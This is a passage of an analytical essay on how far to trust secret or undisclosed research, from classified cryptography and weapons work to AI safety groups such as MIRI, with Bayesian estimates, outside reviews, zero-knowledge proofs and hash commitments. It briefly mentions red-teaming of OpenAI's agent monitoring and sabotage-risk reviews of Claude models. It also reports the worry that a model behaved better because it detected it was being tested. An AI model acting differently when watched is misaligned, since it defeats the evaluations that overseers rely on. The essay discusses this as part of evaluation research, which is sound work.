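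That September, The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reported that OpenAI's system had solved all 12 problems at the ICPC world finals, one more than the best human team. The olympiad result is confirmed as far as the proofs are concerned, and this later success suggests it wasn't a fluke.

### Proofs from unreleased models

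By late 2026, models that outsiders couldn't use were settling open mathematical questions as well as contest problems, which have known answers. Mathematicians could still check the results.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do on the list −7, 2, 4, 5, 9. A standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) disproved it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. Going by the exponents alone, this saves only about 1 per cent of the steps on a list of a million numbers, but any reduction in the exponent refutes the assumption.

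In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. Their reworking is a much better check on the proof than a grader's approval, because they could hardly have improved the argument without understanding it. Readers can check their version without access to the model.

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about shapes. According to the conjecture, any four-dimensional space that can be stretched and bent to match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be made to match it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how the model's six papers construct "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible.

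The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, but they don't have to trust OpenAI or the model.

A correct proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, how much the search cost or how much people helped. Companies also choose which proofs to publish, which creates a selection effect. OpenAI had less choice at the olympiad because other people set the six problems, but it could still have withheld a bad result.

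Outsiders usually need access to an AI system to test claims about its safety, because most of these claims can't be checked by reading a proof. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that reviewers with such access had found gaps in one of OpenAI's internal safety systems. OpenAI has since extended that system.

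## How often hidden results proved real, and which features the real ones shared

Nobody has a complete list of secret research results, so nobody knows what share of them was real. We can still count the cases from GCHQ to OpenAI, as long as the rule for including them is clear.

The table includes cases in which a closed group had, or was said to have, a specific technical result or capability while outsiders had no access to the evidence. Each project counts once, so GCHQ's three encryption methods share a row. The table excludes forecasts, such as MIRI's hopes for its new research directions, and denials, such as Inman's denial that the NSA had weakened DES. It also excludes proofs from unreleased AI models, because readers got the proofs along with the announcements. The last column gives the time between the result or claim and when outsiders could first check at least part of it.

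| Case | Kind of claim | How people checked it | Outcome | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's public-key encryption | Silent | Released papers and American files | Confirmed | 27 |
| US military laser guide stars | Silent | Astronomers repeated the work | Confirmed | 8 |
| Secret design rules of DES | Announced | Independent rediscovery | Confirmed | 16 |
| Livermore's X-ray laser | Announced | Rival laboratory and auditors | Overstated | 2 |
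| Remote viewing as a source of intelligence | Announced | Outside experts | Refuted | 23 |
| Fusion ignition in underground bomb tests | Announced | Cleared committee, later laser experiments | Unresolved, probably real | Still hidden |
| The NSA's claim to public-key encryption in the 1960s | Announced | Partly released memorandum | Unresolved, probably wrong | Still hidden |
| Soares's solution to the tiling problem | Announced | Nobody has | Unresolved | Still hidden |
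| Soviet beam weapon at Semipalatinsk | Attributed | Visit | Refuted | 15 |
| Soviet anti-satellite lasers at Sary Shagan | Attributed | Visit | Refuted for the building in the drawing | 4 |
| Soviet germ-weapons work at Sverdlovsk | Attributed | Investigation in the city | Confirmed | 13 |
| OpenAI's Q* | Attributed | Comparison with a later product | Unresolved, probably real | Still hidden |

Both silent results were real. Of the six announced but withheld results, one was real as described, one was overstated, one was false and three are unresolved. Attributed programmes did about as badly, with one confirmed, two refuted and one unresolved.

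The count for announced results depends heavily on what one does with the doubtful cases, meaning those marked overstated or unresolved.

| Kind of claim | Confirmed, leaving out unresolved cases | All doubtful cases scored as false | All doubtful cases scored as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Announced but withheld | 1 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Attributed | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

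The same six announced results could support a success rate of 17 per cent or 83 per cent. Neither figure is sensible, because the higher one requires believing Inman's claim about the NSA and the lower one treats the fusion ignition as false, although it was probably real.

The counts would also change under a different rule for which cases to include. IBM's discovery of differential cryptanalysis was a silent result, and listing it separately would bring the count for silent results to three out of three. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) mentions another candidate, gamma-ray bursts, which are now a major subject in astronomy and were first detected by secret American monitoring for illegal Soviet nuclear tests. Including the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was an installation and not research, would bring the count for attributed programmes to two out of four.

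### How little a small count settles

A reasonable compromise for announced results is to count the X-ray laser and the fusion ignition as real, since both probably existed in some form. This count would exclude the NSA's claim and Soares's, which nobody can check, and include MIRI's new directions as a failure. That gives three successes out of five.

Suppose that announced results have some underlying success rate, and that before looking at any cases we consider every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a uniform prior. A rate of 60 per cent would produce exactly three successes in five about 35 per cent of the time. A rate of 30 per cent would do so about 13 per cent of the time, and a rate of 90 per cent about 7 per cent of the time. The count therefore makes rates near 60 per cent more believable without ruling out the others. Averaging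 all the possible rates, weighted in this way, gives a simple formula:

expected rate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 4/7, or about 57 per cent

There is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate at which hidden results prove real lies between about 22 and 88 per cent. On the stricter count, in which one of three proved real, the expected rate is 40 per cent and the range is 7 to 81 per cent. Even for the silent results, both of which proved real, the range is 29 to 99 per cent.

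These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. Livermore had a part in both the X-ray laser and the fusion tests, so the two projects may have succeeded or failed for the same reasons. If 60 of 100 cases were successes, and those cases were a fair sample of all secrets, the range would shrink to about 50 to 69 per cent.

### Which secrets come out

In a hypothetical set of 100 secret results, 50 are real. If 40 per cent of the real ones eventually come out but only 10 per cent of the false ones, because people like to reveal their successes and forget their failures, outsiders see 20 real results and 5 false ones and conclude that 80 per cent of secrets are real. If false results come out more easily and the two percentages are swapped, outsiders see 5 real results and 20 false ones and conclude that 20 per cent are real, although the true share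 is still 50 per cent.

More generally, let p be the share of secrets that are real, r the rate at which real ones come out and f the rate at which false ones do. Then:

observed share = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The top of the fraction counts the real results that come out, and the bottom counts everything that comes out. Dividing the real results by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

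observed odds = true odds × (r / f)

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 1, but real results come out at four times the rate of false ones (r/f = 4), so outsiders see odds of 4 to 1. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so even a small leak would give an unbiased picture if real and false results were equally likely to come out. But outsiders can't learn that ratio from the count itself, and more cases released in the same way would only make them surer of the wrong figure.

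The main reason to distrust the silent results' perfect record is that failures are less likely to be revealed. People are prouder to reveal results that are real, and GCHQ would hardly have publicised an encryption scheme that didn't work. A failed project may also leave no result to reveal. Outsiders know about MIRI's fruitless research push of 2020 and 2021 only because Sabien mentioned it in a forum comment.

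Scandals expose failures more often than successes. The public learned about the X-ray laser dispute from Woodruff's leaked complaint. MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control, failed in secret and came out in the 1970s. According to *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024), it affected intelligence reforms for decades. Expensive failures are also hard to hide. Galison cites the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, an unworkable special access programme on which the Pentagon spent some $2.7 billion.

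Invited visits will tend to refute accusations, because a government has most reason to open a building when the accusation about it is false. The Soviet government let Americans see the weak lasers at Sary Shagan in 1989 while it was still hiding its germ-weapons factories. This bias doesn't explain the result at Semipalatinsk, which the Americans visited after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Routine releases are the least biased toward either successes or failures, because a date or a general policy triggers them. In the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed a complete list of American nuclear tests, with their yields, and most of the previously classified research on inertial confinement fusion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But she did not release the detailed results of the underground capsule tests.

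The amount still hidden is very uncertain. Galison estimated that the classified world was five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries. One of his calculations assumed about 10 pages for each of the 33 million classification decisions in 2001, or 330 million new secret pages. Harvard's libraries added about 60 million pages in a year. But page counts are a poor measure of discoveries, because more than 99 per cent of those decisions only repeated an existing secret in a new document, and many secrets are plans or intelligence reports, not science.

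Historians can't easily correct the sample. Few hold security clearances, and those who do can't freely publish what they learn, according to the editorial *Secret Science* (Martin, Naylor and Staley, 2023).

### Eleven thousand secret patents

At the end of the Second World War, the US government released a large group of secret inventions almost all at once, regardless of their merit. From July 1940, the Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and it suspended work on their applications while the orders lasted. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, puts the number of orders at about 11,200, covering radar, synthetic rubber, cryptography and much else.

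Technical staff from four agencies read the applications, and a recommendation from any one agency was enough to make an invention secret. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention had a direct bearing on the war and whether it could help the enemy. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted most of the remaining secrecy orders at once. By the end of the year fewer than 800 were left, most of them on nuclear energy. Apart from those, real and false results were released at nearly the same rate, as a fair count requires.

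Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives. By 1979 the Patent Office had granted patents on 75 per cent of them. The same reviewers had considered roughly 19,000 other applications without making them secret, and 13,131 of those, or about 69 per cent, became patents. The secret inventions were therefore patented at least as often as the most similar open ones.

Gross then counted how often later patents cited the secret ones. Secret patents received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same technical class and year, an extra 2.6 on an average of 4.6. He also tracked words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. In 1945, words from the secret patents suddenly became more common in books relative to words from open patents, and stayed that way.

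This is good evidence that the reviewers picked important inventions, but much weaker evidence that the inventions worked as described. Citations then came mostly from patent examiners, who cited earlier inventions because they resembled the new one. An examiner could cite a radar design that had never worked well. Examiners also did not have to build a device and measure its performance before granting a patent.

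The inventors also hadn't chosen secrecy. They wrote their applications expecting the patent office to publish them and rivals to read them, so they had ordinary reasons to be careful. The sample therefore has little bearing on people who expect that no outsider will ever check their claims.

Gross mainly studied the harm secrecy did. Among firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945, which spent only months under secrecy, were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. He adjusted for each patent's technical class and year. Most of the difference came from citations by inventions filed three or four years later, so secrecy seems to have deprived the economy of a generation of follow-up work without making people forget the original ideas for good. He found no such loss among the contractors, who could ask permission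 to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

### What the real results had in common

Six of the cases left enough of a record to compare how people checked the work while it was still secret.

| Case | Test that could fail | Experts without a stake | Second laboratory | Seller seeking funds or customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ's encryption | Yes, mathematical proof | Colleagues only | NSA | No |
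| Laser guide stars | Yes, comparison with a real star | Some, through Jason | Lincoln Laboratory | Yes |
| DES design rules | Yes, attempts to break the cipher | No | NSA | Yes |
| Fusion ignition | Yes, and many capsules failed | Academy committee | Los Alamos | Yes |
| X-ray laser | Not with the early instruments | Few at first | Los Alamos | Yes |
| Remote viewing | Only a weak one | None until 1995 | None with full access | Yes |

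Having something to sell didn't distinguish the claims that held up from those that failed. IBM wanted customers for its cipher, the idea of laser guide stars began with a company's proposal to the Pentagon, and Livermore wanted a bigger laser when it cited the underground fusion tests. Outsiders have reason to be warier of a claim that comes with a request for money, but not, on this record, to dismiss it.

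The results that proved real differed most clearly from the others in how they were tested. Fugate could compare his laser's readings with those from a real star, whereas Livermore's reflectors could glow whether or not the X-ray laser worked. The evidence for remote viewing relied mostly on the judgement of the man who ran the programme.

A second laboratory helped only when its findings reached the people making decisions. Teller wrote his letter about the desk-sized weapon four months after Los Alamos had seen little or no sign of the X-ray laser's beam. With DES, by contrast, the NSA's codebreakers examined the cipher before the government adopted it. Disinterested experts seem less essential, since the NSA had its own interests in DES. Six cases can only suggest a pattern, especially when one chooses which features to compare after knowing how the cases ended.

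### Checking inside classified research

People with clearance have disagreed about how well secret research corrects its own mistakes. In July 1970 the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, warned that classification could easily do more harm than good by "stifling critical discussion and review". The board wanted to keep most research open and protect mainly detailed designs and production methods. It thought the Pentagon could cut the volume of secret technical information by perhaps 90 per cent.

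Teller served on the task force behind that report, 13 years before he told Keyworth that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. The task force argued that isolation from scientific peers was lowering the quality of classified work, and that the laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the best people. One member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. The board also examined a special access programme called Eighth Card and concluded that the Pentagon should never have restricted it so tightly.

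The American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released wartime research in 1946, and work on nuclear reactors accelerated after a similar decision in the 1950s. These examples suggest that fields progress faster when research is open, but they don't show how often secret results are wrong.

The board also thought that no one had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, and that one shouldn't count on keeping vital information secret for more than a year. But Ellis had written his proof of public-key encryption six months earlier, and open researchers took another six years to reach the same idea. The board may have been less wrong than this suggests, because it was thinking of rival governments, which have spies.

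Arvin Quist, who worked on classification at the Oak Ridge nuclear complex, thought poor review might be among the most harmful effects of secrecy. He argues in *Security Classification of Information* that a classified report reaches few readers, perhaps none expert enough to find its errors, so people may follow dead ends for longer. This is plausible, but he supports it with other insiders' opinions and gives no count of errors. *Working with Secrets*, a page from LASG, a group that campaigns on Los Alamos, reproduces a young weapons designer's complaint from a 1990 book by Debra Rosenthal. "There's no peer review of the work that's done here," he told her. Rosenthal calls him disgruntled, and he was hoping to leave.

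There is also evidence that secret research was seriously checked. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a classified community in the national laboratories, with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. The Pentagon's *Journal of Defense Research* sent secret papers to referees in the usual way. The Defense Science Board (1985) reported that the journal rejected 32 per cent of papers, accepted 48 per cent with changes and accepted only 20 per cent unchanged.

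Those figures show that referees were willing to reject papers, but not that the papers they accepted were right. In 1984 a Pentagon review board tried to close the journal as a security risk, partly because it sent papers to readers outside the authors' specialities. Such readers are useful critics, and the officials who wanted the strictest secrecy would have removed them. The deputy defence secretary kept the journal going on the science board's advice.

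Nuclear weapons designers faced an even stricter check. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) counts more than 50 formal design competitions between Los Alamos and Livermore during the Cold War. The government had founded Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and its first few designs failed when tested. The laboratories shared the results of failed tests and looked for the flaws together.

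The academies' committee found that the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally in those years because a nuclear test would show whether a design worked. This largely reconciles the designer's complaint with the academies' praise, since a designer might well have seen little peer review while a bad bomb design would still have failed its test. The arrangement was weakest for projects like the X-ray laser, where the instruments could mislead everyone.

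Galison argues that neither the X-ray laser nor the atomic-powered aeroplane could have survived open, international review. He is probably right about the X-ray laser, given how quickly Los Alamos found the fault in its measurements. But open science has expensive failures too, and he doesn't compare how often they occur in open and secret research.

Joseph and Poznansky give a reason to expect secret agencies to produce more extreme results, both good and bad. In their mathematical model, a researcher has a risky idea, and a manager would share the blame if it went wrong. In an open agency, the manager has to approve even a pilot study, and so rejects ideas that are unlikely to work. In a secret agency, the researcher can try the idea without telling the manager and ask for approval only if it shows promise. The manager prefers not to know about this early work, even if monitoring it would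 take no money or effort.

The model's two examples are MKULTRA and CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. They were chosen to illustrate the model, so they can't show that it holds for most agencies. If it does, a list of famous secret breakthroughs is a poor guide to the typical secret project, because the freedom from early checking that produces breakthroughs also produces failures.

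The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and its laboratories have relied more on peer review since then. The National Academies judged this review "healthy and robust" in 2015, but found that Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance for much of it and that Sandia should use more outside experts. They also criticised a competition between the laboratories to design a replacement warhead. Both teams produced innovative designs, but their experts could not criticise each other's work before the government saw the final versions.

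## How much to discount AI safety work that is not disclosed

Los Alamos and Livermore could check each other's work for mistakes, but a small AI safety group that keeps its research private may have no such rival. Its donors have to judge the value of the hidden work from the group's own description and anything it published earlier.

### The case against paying for secret research

In 2016 a pseudonymous writer called Larks began publishing yearly comparisons of AI safety groups for donors. The 2018 edition appeared a month after MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private. Larks thought the danger of sharing some ideas might justify the policy, and that donors who refused to fund secret work would give researchers a financial reason to reveal those ideas.

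But Larks could think of other reasons for a group to publish nothing. It might have produced nothing publishable, its staff might enjoy fooling themselves that they had exciting secrets, or they might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. In 2019 Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but talented, reclusive teams had often spent years on pointless problems.

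Larks considered several ways around the problem, such as that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, or that employees might leak wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas. Donors could also rely on researchers whose moral code they understood and trusted completely, but Larks didn't trust MIRI, or many other groups, that much. Larks had given to MIRI for many years and thought its work groundbreaking, but decided not to donate in 2018 or 2019, mainly because of the lack of disclosure.

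### What MIRI's defenders replied

One reader replied that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Most academics and companies had ignored it, and the few who engaged with it mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. The reader trusted MIRI because its published reasoning about AI risk seemed sound, and because a series of posts in 2018 had made the purpose of its technical research clear. The reader also took Soares's word that he had solved the tiling problem.

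The same reader pointed out that MIRI had been cautious about publishing long before it had a policy on it. After Scott Garrabrant discovered logical induction, a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, MIRI spent almost six months deciding whether to publish it. MIRI hesitated even though it had a strong result to show, which is decent evidence that its worry about publishing was sincere.

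Donors also lose evidence when research is kept private. As commenters remembered it, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of MIRI's research until the logical induction paper, then gave MIRI a substantial donation. A private result couldn't have changed a sceptical funder's mind in that way.

A group's past publications are good evidence that it is competent, but they become less relevant as its work changes. MIRI earned its reputation with mathematics, but its undisclosed projects included building software and looking for a new way to train AI. MIRI later reported that the main project had largely failed.

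A researcher funded by MIRI suggested judging a group by its public output alone and treating the hidden part as overhead. Donors who follow this rule don't have to trust anybody. But Larks found that MIRI had published almost nothing in 2018, so the rule would probably have led to the same decision that year.

In another discussion, a commenter proposed giving proven researchers something like academic tenure. Donors would pay them to work on private ideas but wouldn't take instructions from them based on work they hadn't shared. The distinction is useful because a 10 per cent chance of success can justify funding a project but not changing one's plans on the researcher's word. Someone replied that many people in AI say they have secrets that could lead to human-level AI, and that without specific evidence, outsiders should give each of them almost no chance of being right.

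### The probability that one claim is real

That reply was about the *prior*, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence for it. New evidence changes the prior according to its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a group has solved a problem, or odds of 1 to 4. The group then announces a solution without showing it. The donor guesses that a group with a real solution is twice as likely to make this announcement as a group without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the probability rises to 1/3.

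Next, an outside reviewer reads the hidden work and endorses it. If the reviewer would endorse a real result 90 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The odds that the result is real rise from 1:2 to 4.5:2, which is a probability of 4.5/6.5, or about 69 per cent.

Nobody has measured these inputs, so they are illustrative. The table shows the effect of changing them. The last column assumes a lenient reviewer who endorses 60 per cent of false results.

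| Prior | Likelihood ratio of the announcement | After the announcement | After a strict reviewer endorses it | After a lenient reviewer endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 18% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| 20% | 2 | 33% | 69% | 43% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 85% | 65% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 90% | 75% |

Announcing a solution takes almost no effort, so the announcement's likelihood ratio is probably low. If groups that wrongly believed they had a solution announced it as readily as groups that had found one, the ratio would be 1 and the donor would learn nothing from the announcement.

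An endorsement is weaker evidence if the group can choose which reviews to publish. Suppose it privately asks three strict reviewers, who judge independently, and publishes only a favourable review. The chance that at least one reviewer endorses the result is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³) if the result is false and almost 100 per cent if it is real. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 4.5 to about 2, which lowers the probability that an endorsed result is real from 69 per cent to about 51. A group can avoid this by naming its reviewer in advance and promising to publish the review whether or not it is favourable.

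The historical cases suggest a higher starting point, with an expected success rate of 57 per cent for announced results. Because the groups in those cases had already announced their results, this figure replaces the 1/3 in the example, not the 20 per cent. A strict reviewer's endorsement would raise it to about 86 per cent. But the 57 per cent had a range of 22 to 88 per cent, so the probability after an endorsement could be anywhere from 56 to 97 per cent.

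### Real, large and useful

A real result may be smaller than its holders say, and even a large one may do little good if nobody else can use it. A donor therefore needs three separate discounts:

value of a hidden result = chance it is real × share of the stated size × share of the good it does unpublished

A donor can express the value of undisclosed work as a fraction of what it would be worth if the result were real, as large as stated and public. Suppose the result has a 1/3 chance of being real, the donor expects a real result to be half as large as stated, and it would do 40 per cent as much good unpublished. The fraction is then 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.07. If a strict reviewer endorses the result, the chance that it is real rises to 0.69 and the fraction to about 0.14. If the reviewer also confirms the stated size, the fraction doubles to about 0.28.

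The X-ray laser mainly needed the second discount, because it probably existed but was much too dim to be a weapon. GCHQ's encryption needed the third, because it was real but GCHQ didn't use it in the early years and nobody else could.

The third factor is close to 1 when the holder builds the systems that need the result and those systems pose most of the danger. An AI company that finds a way to stop its models from deceiving its staff can use it the next time it trains one, but other companies would still be training models without it. The factor is usually much lower for a small institute that doesn't build advanced AI, unless it can pass the method privately to someone who does. If MIRI was right that some safety ideas are dangerous to share, the factor for those ideas could even be above 1, because publishing them would do more harm than good.

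Security flaws are an example of results that can be useful without being public, since the software's maintainers can fix them before anyone else hears of them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' findings and confirmed 94.2 per cent of them. Anthropic hired the firms, but they had to reproduce each flaw to confirm it.

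Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without outside review. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had fixed 629 of them, or about 12 per cent. That share should rise, because fixes take time. But many other confirmed flaws were still unreported, so most of the findings, though real, had not yet made anyone safer.

### Demonstrations and outside reviewers

A group can offer some evidence for a hidden result without revealing it. The simplest way is to demonstrate that a system can do something at least once, as OpenAI did for mathematics with its olympiad proofs. Demonstrations are less convincing for safety, because a model that behaves well in a hundred tests might still behave badly in a situation nobody tried, or might have detected that it was being tested.

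A group can also point to its comparable public work, which was the main reason MIRI's defenders gave for trusting MIRI. Such work shows that the group can get similar results, but not that it has got the one it is announcing.

An outside reviewer can examine the hidden evidence. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, and let METR read the full text. METR (2025) found the cuts in the public version justified and agreed that the risk was low, but thought some of the intermediate conclusions might be overconfident. The reviewers acknowledged that their methods wouldn't work against a developer who tried to game the review.

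METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also worried that the model might have behaved better in tests because it detected that it was being tested. Part of METR's confidence came from public evidence, since the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

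Donors can't treat a review like this as the simple endorsement assumed in the calculation above. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all the reasoning, and it is hard to say how often it would give a similar review to a report that was wrong.

Reviewers can help readers by saying where their conclusions depend on secret evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. This lets readers judge most of the argument without taking METR's word for it.

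### Proving a result without showing it

For some results, a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing why, can partly replace a reviewer. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) developed a way to do this for computer-checked proofs in Lean. Someone with a Lean proof of a public theorem can show that they have it while keeping it secret, though other people still have to agree on what the theorem says.

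Google tried something similar in 2026 with a new method for breaking encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break the codes that protect many cryptocurrencies, and the part of the attack that takes the most computing resources is a calculation called point addition. Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, had found a way to do it with far fewer resources. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he recalls objections that publishing the method might help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, Google published a zero-knowledge proof that the method existed. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the proof would let others verify the claim without learning how to carry out the attack.

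Google wrote a public program that takes a secret *circuit*, the list of operations a quantum computer would perform. The program runs the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checks the answers, and counts the operations and the qubits, which are a quantum computer's units of memory. The zero-knowledge proof shows that Google ran this program on some circuit and got the published figures. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the circuit.

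About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the company's researcher found bugs in Google's program. By giving an operation an invalid code number, he could make the program carry it out without counting it. His proof, for a circuit that supposedly used none of the most demanding operations, passed Google's check. Google fixed the bugs, and its own figures were unaffected. But anyone who had accepted the original proof was also trusting that the program had no such bugs, which is different from trusting the scientists.

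About two months after Google made its claim, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented a circuit that needs 1,192 qubits, compared with Google's 1,175, and slightly fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. This confirmed Google's claim much sooner than any of the classified results was confirmed.

Gidney hadn't expected the secret to last the year, because the main ideas were already in his team's earlier papers. He also thinks that announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem and helps them by revealing that a solution exists. Criminals and governments also learn whom to threaten for the details. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

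### Anagrams, sealed packets and hashes

Scientists announced results without revealing them long before computers. BSHM's *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics* explains that they published discoveries as ciphers when they needed time to perfect them and feared that someone else would claim the credit. In 1676, according to MacTutor's *Robert Hooke*, the English scientist published his theory of springs as the anagram ceiiinosssttuv. He later rearranged the letters into *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force", which means that pulling twice as hard on a spring stretches it twice as far.

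Hachette Learning's *Robert Hooke* says that Hooke used the anagram partly to give himself time to verify the law. He was right, at least for springs that aren't stretched too far, but the anagram would have looked just as good if he had been wrong. It also didn't fully commit him to that law, because its 14 letters can be arranged in about 1.2 billion orders, and another order could in principle have spelled out a different theory.

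A sealed packet preserves a claim's exact wording. The Academy of Sciences in Paris accepts papers in sealed envelopes and opens them only when the author or the author's heirs ask, or after 100 years, according to *On the Exchanges between W. Doeblin and B. Hostinský* (2024). Scientists who couldn't publish for racial or political reasons used the procedure during the German occupation. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin sent the academy a packet in February 1940 and died that June. The academy opened it in May 2000. In *The Doeblin affair*, Kahane credits the historian Bernard Bru with discovering that the packet existed and getting it opened.

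The packet contained important work on random motion. *Comments on the life and mathematical legacy of Wolfgang Doeblin* (Bru and Yor, 2002) translated its main results and discussed what they contribute to the modern theory. Zverkina (2016) credits Doeblin with a formula now named after Kiyoshi Itô, who published it in 1942. Doeblin did have the result first, but it did no good for 60 years, so the third discount was total. The academy's custody of the packet settles its date and wording, but mathematicians still had to read the paper to find out whether it was correct.

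The modern equivalent is a *hash commitment*, a short published code computed from a hidden text. The program that computes it turns any text into a code of fixed length, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. With a good program, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. When the holder publishes the text, anyone can run the program on it and check that the codes match. If the text is easy to guess, outsiders could identify it by computing the codes for likely guesses, so the holder should add a long string of random characters to the text before computing the code.

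According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic published commitments of this kind in April 2026, when more than 99 per cent of the flaws its new model had found were still unfixed. By November its list had 7,349 entries. The entries' dates come from Anthropic's own records, and some may be earlier than the day the code was computed or first listed. An old copy of the list held by an outsider would be better evidence of when an entry appeared.

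A dishonest holder could also commit to ten predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries on the list, marked as withdrawn.

A single commitment should barely change a donor's estimate of how likely a result is to be real, because a group with a false result could publish one just as easily. Commitments become useful when a group makes many and eventually opens them all. MIRI, for example, could publish a commitment to its staff's private forecasts each year and open them all after ten years. Donors could then see how often the forecasts had been right, and MIRI would have revealed nothing in the meantime.

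### How far the comparison with classified research goes

The secret ciphers and telescopes had clear tests, and so did Google's circuit, which had to give the right answers with a stated number of qubits. Much alignment research has no such test. If a group says it understands why AI systems develop goals of their own, there may be no measurement that could prove the claim wrong, and the AI systems needed for a real test may not exist yet.

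Reviewers are more likely to approve a false result when they have nothing to measure, which is a good reason to discount such results more. In the example above, replacing the strict reviewer with a lenient one cuts the probability that an endorsed result is true from 69 to 43 per cent.

The size of the group also matters, because a small institute can't provide as much internal criticism as a large project can. The Manhattan Project, which people sometimes cite as proof that secret research can succeed, employed a large share of the West's best physicists, and its scientific leaders wanted them to discuss the work freely with each other.

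However, published alignment research is also hard to check, so outsiders lose less when a group hides it than when a group hides a cipher. Suppose donors would give an alignment result only a 50 per cent chance of being real even after reading it. If they give the hidden version a 33 per cent chance, secrecy has reduced their estimate by a third. Confidence in a published cipher can reach almost 100 per cent, so the same 33 per cent for a hidden one would be a reduction of two-thirds. MIRI's defenders made a similar point when they said that few people had checked its open work.

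Secrecy causes only part of the uncertainty, but a donor deciding where to send money still has to count all of it. Published work also stays available, so someone may find a mistake in it or recognize its value years later.

Some alignment results have clear tests, and these don't need a larger discount than a cipher would. Soares's solution to the tiling problem is one such result, because it is mathematics. If he wrote the proof in Lean, he could now use the method that Laufer and his colleagues developed to show that he has it without revealing it. He couldn't do that for his reports of feeling less confused each week, and donors might have struggled to judge that progress even with all of MIRI's notes.
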